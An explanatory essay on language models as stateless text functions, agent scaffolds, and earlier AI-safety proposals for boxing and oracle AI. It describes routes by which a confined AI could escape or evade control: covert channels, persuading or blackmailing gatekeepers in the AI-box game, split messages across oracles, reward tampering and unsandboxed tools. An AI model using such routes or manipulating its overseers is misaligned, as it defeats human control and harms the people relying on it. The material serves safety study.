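# Language models as stateless text functions: where the picture stopped holding for AI safety

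## What it means to call a language model a stateless text function

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each continuation is. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, its weights, until those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. They then adjust the weights further so that the likely continuations are useful replies. In ordinary use, the weights no longer change. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, as do newer programs that write software or operate a web browser for their users.

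In a single call, a language model takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $f(p) \to a$, with a prompt $p$ and an answer $a$, and describes language models as memory-less functions. The programmer crowecawcaw, in *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, uses the term "pure function", which in programming means a function whose output depends only on its input and which changes nothing else. Older writing on AI safety discussed at length confined machines that only answer questions, and a model used this way looked very much like one. How far the resemblance goes depends on whether one means the model or the whole system built around it. People easily confuse the two because both usually go by the same product name.

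### From a prompt to a reply

Models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Write $x$ for the input, $\theta$ for the weights, and $y = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ for a reply of $n$ tokens. The standard definition, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, give it, makes the probability of the whole reply a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

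Each factor is the probability of one token, given the input and the tokens before it. Suppose the token "blue" has probability 0.2 after the input "My shirt is", and a full stop has probability 0.5 after "blue". The reply "blue." then has probability 0.1.

To produce a reply, the software runs the model on $x$ and draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit. Welleck and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to drawing a complete reply from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ all at once.

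A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model outputs a score $s(w)$ for every token $w$, and the software converts these scores into probabilities proportional to $\exp(s(w)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the model's own probabilities apply. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so a token that was four times as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. In the limit as $\tau$ goes to zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and the randomness should disappear.

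A stateless text function is a fixed mapping from an input text to a probability distribution over output texts, with nothing kept between calls. Two calls with the same input can give different replies, like two rolls of a die, because each reply is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can read in one call. OpenAI's developer documentation defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes before its answer. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, March 2026) put the usual size at 200,000 tokens, with perhaps a million at the top end. An academic paper takes about 10,000 tokens, so thirty papers exceed the usual window. In each call, the model can use only what is in that window and what training has already put into the weights.

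### A chat in two turns

Chatbots can keep track of a conversation even though the model is stateless, because the software around the model does it. Educated Guesswork's tutorial *Let's build a tool-using agent* shows what happens when the software doesn't. The first version of its chatbot passes each line the user types to a small model, Mistral Small, and prints the response. The user types "My shirt is blue" and gets a compliment on the colour. The user then asks what colour the shirt is, and the model replies that it has no way of knowing what the user is wearing. The model is working properly, but the second call contained only the question, so the first message was not part of the input $x$ in $p_\theta(y \mid x)$.

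The repair takes a few lines of code. The program keeps a list of everything the user has typed and everything the model has returned, and it sends the whole list with every call. If $x_1$ is the first message, $y_1$ the first reply and $u_2$ the second message, the second input is now

$$x_2 = x_1 + y_1 + u_2$$

where the plus sign means joining texts end to end. The second call now gives the right answer, from the same model with the same weights.

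The token count shows this growth. In Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, a greeting to Claude comes to 12 input tokens. The next request has 30 because it includes the greeting and the reply as well as the new question. The guide also says that developers may write the earlier replies themselves, and its example includes such a reply. Developers can do this because the model is stateless. It has no record of its own to compare with the transcript, so an invented reply in ordinary text enters the function exactly as a real one would.

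Providers have begun offering to store the transcript for their customers. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores a conversation and deletes it within an hour of its last use, and OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. The model is still stateless, because these features only move the transcript from the customer's computer to the provider's. OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a stored chain of responses as input, even though the customer has sent only the newest message. As Waites puts it, a chatbot appears from outside to map a message to a message, but it actually maps a message and a history to a reply and a longer history, which is fed back in where the user does not see it.

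### Identical prompts, different outputs

The definition needs a correction for a model that serves many people at once. At temperature zero, the same prompt should give the same reply every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download. This produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

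The cause is that computers hold numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting tiny discrepancy can swap two tokens whose scores nearly tie, and the runs then drift apart because they are continuing different text. Thinking Machines reject the more familiar explanation, that parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order, and their fix supports them. When they rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller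 model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

Strictly speaking, the output of a hosted model depends on how many other people are using the server as well as on the text, so it isn't quite a function of the text. The model is still stateless, because no content passes between users and nothing carries over to the next call. But an investigator who has the logged prompt behind a bad reply can't count on reproducing that reply, even at temperature zero.

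### The agent loop

A chat displays the model's output to a person, but in an agent other software processes it first. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. "Harness", "wrapper" and "scaffold" all name the ordinary software around a model that builds its input, carries out its requests and calls it again. The scaffold's tools are pieces of ordinary code that, for example, search the web or run a command. A tool call is model output that the scaffold parses and carries out as an action. An agent is a model and a scaffold that act through tools in a loop, in pursuit of a task. Willison (2025) had avoided the word "agent" because people used it to mean different things, but in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* he adopted nearly the same one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

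In symbols, let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, meaning the full text that goes into the model, and let $s_t$ be the state of the environment, meaning everything the tools can read or change. One round of the loop has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_t &\sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t) && \text{the model produces an output}\\
a_t &= \mathrm{parse}(y_t) && \text{the scaffold finds the action in it}\\
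(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) &\sim E(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t) && \text{the environment changes and returns an observation}\\
c_{t+1} &= C(c_t, y_t, o_{t+1}) && \text{the scaffold builds the next context}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the parser finds no tool call, the loop stops and $y_t$ goes to the user. Most of this notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same loop and samples each action based on the history of observations and actions so far. The rule $C$ comes from *Agent-R1* (2025), where it may append the new observation to the context, which is the simplest choice, or summarize or rearrange the context.

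A comparison in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows what the loop adds. When developers train a model on single replies, the formal problem has one state (the prompt) and one move (the reply), and then it ends. An agent's problem runs over many steps, the state changes between them, and the model's input contains only a partial view of that state. The paper also divides an agent's outputs into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and actions, which fetch information or change something. This division is useful, but it depends on software outside the model. The model produces the special tokens that mark an action the same way it produces any other token, and a parser detects them and treats the marked string as an action.

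Educated Guesswork gives the example of a model with two tools, one that reads a room's temperature and one that turns on the heat. The model's instruction is to check the living room and turn on the heat if the temperature is below 40 °C.

1. The context $c_1$ holds the instruction and the descriptions of the tools. The model's output is a request to read the temperature in the living room. The scaffold runs the tool, gets 25, and appends both the request and the result.
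2. The context $c_2$ now includes the 25. The output is a request to turn on the heat. The scaffold runs that tool too and appends its result, "The heat is now on".
3. Given $c_3$, the output contains no tool call, only a sentence reporting the temperature and the fact that the heat is on. The scaffold shows it to the user and stops.

That makes three calls to one fixed function, each with a longer input than the last. The tutorial has no real thermometer or heater. The first tool always returns 25, and the second only returns its sentence. If a real boiler had been attached, the model would have received the same text, and the probabilities of its outputs would have been the same. In an earlier version, the heating tool returned an empty string, and the model then wrote in its answer that it had no tools, although it had just used two. The accuracy of an agent's final report is limited by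 the text the scaffold feeds back to the model.

Commercial agents run the same loop for longer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which works on files on the user's computer. In Bolin's example, the user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, its introductory text file. The model first outputs a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt for the next call. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final reply. Bolin notes that the main output is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine, rather than the reply.

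### What has state and what does not

Taken together, the four lines of the loop turn one pair into the next:

$$(c_t, s_t) \longrightarrow (c_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$$

The weights $\theta$ are held constant, and every call is as stateless as the ones in the shirt example. Codex is deliberately designed this way. Bolin explains that the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time to keep requests "fully stateless", partly for customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. A Codex session still has state, because its transcript and the files on disk change as it runs. That state belongs to the context and environment together, and therefore to the system as a whole, so a stateless model can be part of a stateful agent.

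An early step can thus affect a later one through the context or through the environment, and the two may not match. If someone deletes the transcript after the second step of the heating task, in a house with a real boiler, the next call has no record of the earlier steps, but the heat is still on. An edited file likewise stays edited, and a new session that opens it reads what the old session wrote (persistent memory stores do this on purpose). The context can also be out of date. crowecawcaw describes agents that read a file early in a session and keep that copy in the context after a person or a formatting program has changed the file. The later outputs are then based on text that no longer matches the file on disk.

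The context is also not a faithful record of the session. When it approaches the size of the window, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter text, a step known as compaction. Waites tested this by setting the threshold so low that a single message triggered compaction, which reduced a context of 3,404 tokens to a summary of 541. When he asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it said no, and under further questioning it described the summary as a briefing that the system had supplied at the start of the conversation. After Waites added one line to the input giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly with the same prompts. He explains the mistake by saying that the agent's subjective time begins at the summary. A simpler explanation is that the function's only input was $c_t$, which contained nothing to distinguish a summary made by compaction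 from one supplied at the outset.

How much of the environment an agent's actions can reach depends on its tools and the machine they run on. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent's code can reach, for instance by allowing it to write only in certain folders or by cutting off the network. These limits apply to particular tools. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers the tool that Codex provides for running commands, but tools that users connect from elsewhere are outside it and have to enforce their own restrictions. An agent's sandbox can therefore cover one tool and not another, even though the model requests both in the same way, by producing text.

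## Boxing and oracle AI: the arguments made before language models

The problem of running an untrusted program is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, which he called a service, and wants it to do its work without passing the data to the program's owner. An accountant who enters clients' records into rented tax software is in this position. Lampson set aside the possibility that the service does its job badly, because wrong output leaves the customer with evidence and a leak usually doesn't.

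He listed seven ways for the data to get out. If the service has memory, it can store the data and return them the next time its owner calls it. It can write a permanent file for the owner, write a temporary one that the owner checks at intervals, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. It can encode data in the bill. On systems that stop one program from opening a file while another has it open, the service can signal through a file it has permission only to read, opening it for a one and leaving it closed for a zero. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file, and two more files act as clocks to synchronize the programs. Finally, the service can vary the load it puts on the machine, and another program can read the pattern from the machine's speed.

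Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program "must be memoryless", as a stateless text function is by definition. It is harder to stop the program from leaking information while it runs. Forbidding it to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson thought this impractical, because the ban would have to cover even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He proposed instead that any program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. The operating system has to be trusted, and whoever writes it has to find and block every channel through which information could leak. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity.

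Some channels, such as the bill and the load on the machine, have to stay open. He suggested letting the customer specify in advance what goes into them. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk reads until the load matches the specification. An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate, but even one bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, or about 10,000 characters of plain text.

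The closed-boundary assumption is the belief that every channel between a system and the world is known and limited. Lampson treated it as something to establish, channel by channel. But his problem leaves one channel entirely open, because the service is supposed to send its results to the customer. Later writers on AI worried mainly about that channel.

### The person reading the answer

Boxing means restricting an AI system's contact with the world to a few controlled channels. An oracle AI is meant to affect the world only by answering questions. Most early writers on these ideas argued that limiting a machine to text would not make it safe, because the text could influence whoever read it. People now often credit them with the opposite view.

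In 2002 Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used a role-playing game to argue against his opponents' proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He claimed that an AI more capable than any human would persuade its keepers to release it. When his opponents said that nothing could persuade them, he offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, with the sceptic as gatekeeper. He promised to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end, but both gatekeepers let him out.

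The rules Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards forbid the person playing the AI from offering real money or making real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count as a win, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine. If the gatekeeper allows the AI "input-only" internet access that can send arbitrary requests for web pages, Yudkowsky says a real AI could obviously use it to escape, but the player still has not won until the gatekeeper decides to release the AI. Both players must keep the conversation secret.

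He fairly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later played three more games, for stakes in the thousands of dollars, and lost two, for a total of three wins in five. Because of the secrecy, nobody can check which arguments worked or whether a second gatekeeper would have resisted them. The games count against the claim that a resolute person can always say no, since a human player with no special powers got past three people, but they don't show how often a real system would succeed. The set-up also gives the AI one advantage, since nobody resets it between questions and it can draw on everything said over two hours or more.

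The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 by a different route. He considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, which he called a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines. He judged a leakproof one impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is useful only if people can observe it, and observing it lets information out. If the system can also talk to its makers, it can argue for its release by describing the diseases it would cure and the people who will die while they wait.

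Chalmers wanted to stop information from getting in as well as out, because a sufficiently capable system with access to human texts could model human psychology and work out what would make an observer release it, even without speaking to anyone. He recommended not communicating with such a system, keeping information about people away from it, and removing quirks from the simulation that would reveal a designer. A language model is trained on human writing, so it starts with the kind of information Chalmers wanted to withhold. He still thought simulated worlds were a good place for early and weaker systems, and almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. He did not rely on memory loss, since his simulated systems go on existing and their makers can slow them down while deciding what to do.

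Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed stricter confinement. In his protocol, people submit only questions that have two equally likely answers and that they could answer themselves, and experts review each question first. The reply is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. This is much closer to Lampson's idea of bounding a channel than to a free conversation. It also removes most of an oracle's value, because people who can work out the answer themselves save only the labour. Yampolskiy thought secure long-term confinement unlikely and claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm, which he hoped would give researchers a little more time.

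In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle could influence its readers through social manipulation, pretended goodwill, blackmail or bribery. It could also give answers that look harmless but change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. This is the hardest risk to guard against, because even a suspicious reader can act on a useful answer.

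Bostrom returned to oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). The encyclopedia article *AI capability control* quotes his definition of an oracle as a question-answering system that might take questions in ordinary language and answer in text. He also suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers, so that people would not have to rely on any single one. Agreement among the oracles is good evidence only if they do not all mislead their readers in the same way. It also depends on something like the independence assumption, the belief that separate runs or copies of a system cannot influence one another.

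All these writers except Lampson thought the main danger lay in how the reader might respond to an answer. They also mostly accepted the inert-output assumption, that an answer does nothing until a person reads it and acts. A persuasive oracle is dangerous even if that assumption is true, because it can persuade a person to do something harmful.

### Rewarding the answers that nobody reads

If the danger lies in what readers do with an oracle's answer, one remedy is to make its reward independent of what they do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) begins with a deliberately bad case. The oracle is perfectly boxed, so it affects the world only through its answers, but at least one possible answer, $e$, would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest reward available. An oracle that maximizes reward then answers $e$ to every question. Switching it off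 before anyone reads its answers would remove this incentive, but also any incentive to be accurate.

The counterfactual oracle uses a random event, called an erasure, to preserve its incentive to be accurate. Let $E$ be the erasure, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $F$ the quantity people want to know.

- Usually there is no erasure. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read $o$.
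- Occasionally there is an erasure, and nobody ever reads $o$. An automatic system waits until the true value of $F$ is known and rewards the oracle according to how close $o$ was.

With $I_E$ equal to 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and with squared error as the measure of accuracy, the reward is $R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2$. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\left[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2\right]$$

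When the erasure happens, nobody reads $o$, so $o$ cannot affect $F$. The variance term is therefore the same for every answer, and the oracle does best by setting $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average value of $F$ when nobody sees the forecast.

Suppose the probability of an erasure is 1%, and a company's profit will be 4 or 8 with equal probability if nobody sees a forecast. The answer 6 misses by 2 either way, so its squared error is 4 and its expected reward is $0.01 \times (-4) = -0.04$. The answer 7 misses by 3 or by 1, so its mean squared error is 5 and its expected reward is $-0.05$. If the oracle gives an escape message $e$, people read it in 99% of cases, but by then the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. In the other 1%, nobody reads it and it scores as a bad forecast, so the best answer is 6.

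Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. In their setup, when people see a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, publication raises the profit to $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$. The network's error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but not on the published ones. If the questions cover all the companies equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts should settle at about 19.

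That error is the downside of a useful property. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would do best by predicting 10.5 for the same company, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. The forecast would be exactly right, but only because people had read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that this is usually the wrong kind of accuracy, because someone who asks about future risks wants a warning that proves false because people acted on it. It proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

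The safety argument for the original design fails if the oracle can gain reward after people read its answer, so the episode must end before they read it, and no later reward may count. The automatic scorer must also be resistant to manipulation, and somebody must settle the question even when the oracle's answer has been erased. For instance, if people ask whether a treatment works, they have to test the treatment even in the cases where they never saw the forecast.

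An erasure must also be complete. A log file that somebody reads later would let $o$ affect $F$, as would a trading program that picks up the forecast before the system hides it. "Unread" therefore has to mean unread by software as well as by people, so the design depends on the closed-boundary assumption.

A subtler problem arises if people repeat a question after an erasure. The first oracle, whose answer was erased, can anticipate that people will ask a second oracle and predict a world in which they read the second answer, so an oracle's influence returns. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. In the online discussion *Oracle paper*, a reader proposed that the oracle should instead assume that all its future answers will be erased. The reply was that such a run of erasures would be very improbable and would leave the user very frustrated, and that every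 answer would then depend on this strange world. With a 1% chance of erasure, the probability of five in a row is one in ten billion.

### Answers too short to be dangerous

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits which answers the oracle can give. Its operators draw up a list of allowed answers, chosen so that none is likely to get the oracle released. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer list might contain every message shorter than the operators' estimate of the shortest dangerous one. A text-only channel is not low-bandwidth in this sense, since a page of 2,000 characters is 16,000 bits at eight bits a character.

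The answers need not be trivial. Suppose that $L$ is a list of five companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. If the oracle picks the company that finishes at rank $r$, it gets a reward of $(5-r)/4$, which is 1 for the best choice and 0 for the worst. But people read the forecast, and buying the recommended shares may push up their price. The safest questions are therefore those whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. For some questions, the reward can come from a comparison. For example, an oracle choosing among research projects could be rewarded for how much better its choice does than a second project that the funders pick at random.

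Restricting each answer is not enough if the oracle can plan across many of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke require that its reward depend only on the next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release. The same thing can happen with two oracles. Suppose operators consider any 5-bit message safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. They have vetted the 32 possible 5-bit messages, but the two halves can form any of 1,024 10-bit messages. If the operators can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, this problem does not arise. If they can check only the combined answer, the oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it works.

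Wiping the machine's memory between questions may not prevent this, because the reset assumption, the belief that nothing from one call or session affects a later one, can fail. *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) examines a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord for an oracle that answers only yes or no and is reset after every answer. The reset deletes the oracle's record, but the people who asked the questions remember the answers and can put them together. Copies of the same program may also arrive at the same plan without exchanging messages. A sequence of one-bit answers could then carry more than one bit, even though each run starts fresh. How much more depends on whether a run can infer its place in the sequence, which the wording of the questions may reveal.

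### A sealed room and an episode that ends

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) allows much longer conversations. Its system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a reinforcement learner that chooses the actions it predicts will earn the most reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are short texts on a screen. The operator types replies and gives each action a reward between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues say the operator is there to judge tasks that no automatic scorer could, not as a safety measure.

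While the door is shut, no information can leave the room. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns zero. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it. "Myopic" means that in episode $i$, which has $m$ steps, the system maximizes only

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right]$$

where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$. Take an episode of ten steps in which ordinary work earns 0.5 a step, for a total of 5. A message that sends the operator out after three steps earns 1.5, whatever the operator then does outside. Taking over the world would come too late to raise the reward, so the system has no reason to try.

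BoMAI keeps the full history of earlier episodes and uses it to improve its model of the world. It could not learn without this memory. Only its objective resets at each episode boundary, so the design can replace the reset assumption with a narrower one, that nothing outside the room can change an episode's rewards after it has ended.

Cohen and colleagues saw a gap here, because those rewards are stored in computer memory. An answer could lead the operator, after leaving, to start a process that alters the stored numbers. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the system's experience is equally consistent with two theories, that reward is the number the operator types or that it is the number the computer ends up storing. An agent that believed the second theory would have a reason to influence the outside world.

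They solve this by making theories of the second kind improbable from the start. Each candidate theory gets a limited amount of working memory, $\ell$ cells, for predicting what happens during an episode, and its prior probability is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A theory that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. With $\beta = 0.5$, twenty extra cells make a theory about a million times less probable. A theory can put off modeling outside events until the gap between episodes, when memory is unlimited.

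From this set-up Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first assumes that the true environment and the policy of a human mentor, who sometimes chooses actions for the system, are among the candidates it considers. In the limit of many episodes, the system then earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, with probability 1. The second result concerns safety and uses a further assumption: any sufficiently accurate theory in which the outside effects of an episode's actions feed back into that episode's rewards needs more memory than the true one. Call a theory benign if it contains no such feedback, and let $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ be the theory that the system finds most probable at the start of episode $i$. Then

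$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\,\exists i_0\ \ \forall i > i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\,\right] = 1$$

With a severe enough penalty on memory, the system will almost certainly reach a point after which it always plans with a benign theory.

The theorem does not establish when that point comes. For the period before it, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that the system will learn early that an open door ends its reward. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Their evidence for the memory assumption is thin. They found that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better-performing entries on a public leaderboard of game-playing and control programs. Nobody could run the system as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

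The operator in the room rewards answers that seem right, so the system still has an incentive to be convincing even when it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this over time, for example by asking in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal. They also consider whether the system could blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside the room. It would need the operator to carry out the threat, so the operator can defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

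An objection from an online discussion of the design is harder to answer. An operator might describe some symptoms and ask whether they call for emergency treatment. If they do, saying so sends the operator out of the room and ends the system's rewards, so the system does better by saying no. The rule that removes the incentive to reach the outside world creates an incentive to keep the operator in the room, which can make the system's answers to some questions dangerous.

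The safety argument depends on the sealed room as well as the episode boundary. If the computer had a network connection while the door was shut, an action could change something outside and so increase the reward before the episode ended. The theory the system ought to learn would then include the feedback the theorem is supposed to exclude, so making the system more accurate would not help.

### The systems outside the box

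Even a perfect box contains only one system, so it does not protect anyone from an equally capable AI that another developer builds without a box. Chalmers saw this difficulty in 2010, and expected that commercial and military competition might lead developers to ignore constraints that slowed their work or reduced what their systems could do.

One reply is that containment was meant to gain time. Yampolskiy asked for little more than that, and Cohen and colleagues hoped that an AI with no ambitions outside its room would let people safely explore solutions to other problems. Whether containment gains enough time depends on how far behind the uncontained systems are. A contained system that helps its makers solve the remaining safety problems in a year is valuable if competitors are five years behind, but much less valuable if they are a month behind.

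*Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy* offers a different defence. It argues that developers would have a reason to build a well-contained AI because it could be enormously useful even if its goals only partly matched theirs. It also relies on regulation to keep AI out of uses where a mismatch would be dangerous, arguing that developers will cut corners under any safety strategy unless governments intervene. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the objection applies only to boxing, since no technical method lets a careful developer make others careful. However, the objection applies to boxing more than to most strategies, because boxing removes so much of what customers would pay for. Yampolskiy's oracle answers one bit at a time, and BoMAI needs a person in a sealed room for every episode. Relaxing either rule would immediately make the product more useful, so competition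 gives developers a reason to do it.

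## From oracles to language models: tool AI, predictors and the assumptions they encouraged

The designers of oracles started with a machine that has aims of its own and tried to keep those aims from doing harm. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why the machine needed aims at all. His essay, reproduced on the forum page *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, criticized the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that advanced AI would always be an agent pursuing a goal. Ten years later, the kind of AI Karnofsky had described seemed to have arrived, since people could ask a language model about almost any subject, and it had no obvious goal and kept nothing afterwards.

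However, a system can be stateless and still have goals. A system lacks goals if nothing in it selects outputs for their effects. A chess program that receives the board, returns a move and stores nothing is stateless, but it selects moves in order to win. It can even follow a plan over forty moves, because the board records the progress so far. Storing information doesn't require a goal either, as a logbook shows. Proof that a language model is stateless is therefore not evidence that it lacks goals.

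### Tool AI and the trouble with explanations

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that almost any software could work this way, because planning and acting are separate steps. Let $D$ be a fixed set of data and $P$ the quantity the user wants to maximize. The first step finds the best action:

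$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[P \mid a, D]$$

In the second step, an agent carries out $a^*$, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. The tool has no instruction to bring about a high value of $P$, so Karnofsky called it a "category error" to describe the tool as wanting something. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

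This argument depends on the tool having no overarching goal, but not on it being stateless. Karnofsky was willing to put a tool through rounds of self-improvement, and to let it collect data with less supervision once people had seen it work as intended. He relied instead on the tool treating the data set $D$ as fixed, except perhaps for a few pre-set safe requests, and displaying a suggestion if more data would help.

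Yudkowsky's reply, published the same year, focused on the display step. The only full justification for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of positions, and nobody can tell by looking at a DNA sequence that it codes for a protein that cures cancer. A powerful planner therefore has to choose which explanation to show, and somebody has to define what makes an explanation good. If a good explanation is one that makes the user's beliefs more accurate, the program is selecting its output for its effect on a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

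The reply does not show that every tool must manipulate its users. Google Maps, for example, draws routes by a fixed rule and doesn't model the driver's reaction. But such a rule gets harder to write as plans become harder to explain. Yudkowsky allowed that this kind of planner might be the best design and objected mainly to treating it as the obvious one. He also disputed that software naturally gives advice rather than acting, since cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without asking anyone.

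A person who reads a plan can catch some errors. The post *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical tool that, when asked to prevent human suffering, lists killing everyone as one plan and curing all diseases as another. Anybody would reject the first. A plan is dangerous when its drawback lies in a detail that the summary omits.

Language models have the separation Karnofsky wanted between producing an output and acting on it, since other software displays or executes the output. But this also makes the tool easy to convert into an agent, because a developer can replace the display step with an execution step in a few lines of code, without changing the model. Readers of Karnofsky's essay raised this objection in 2012, before general-purpose AI tools existed.

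### Why users prefer agents

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory, so security measures would be needed to stop them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) described a more ordinary pressure to build agents, which is that customers want the job done and an agent does more of it than a tool.

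The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time and the rest becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If the person accounts for half of the original time ($h = 0.5$), a tenfold improvement in the software makes the process 1.8 times faster, and no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. The software's owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the software improves. A user who took ten seconds to approve each of 300 tool calls in a Codex session would spend 50 minutes on approvals.

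The person may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also think better than tools. They can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, and when to consult a database or the internet. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool on any task. This argument compares only performance, and a system can score higher on a task while doing more damage. Gwern's "actions" also include events inside a single call, such as attention, the mechanism that lets a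 network give some parts of its input more weight than others. Today's language models use attention and are still stateless text functions, so only the benefits of external actions, such as searching for missing facts and running experiments, are a reason to connect a model to the internet.

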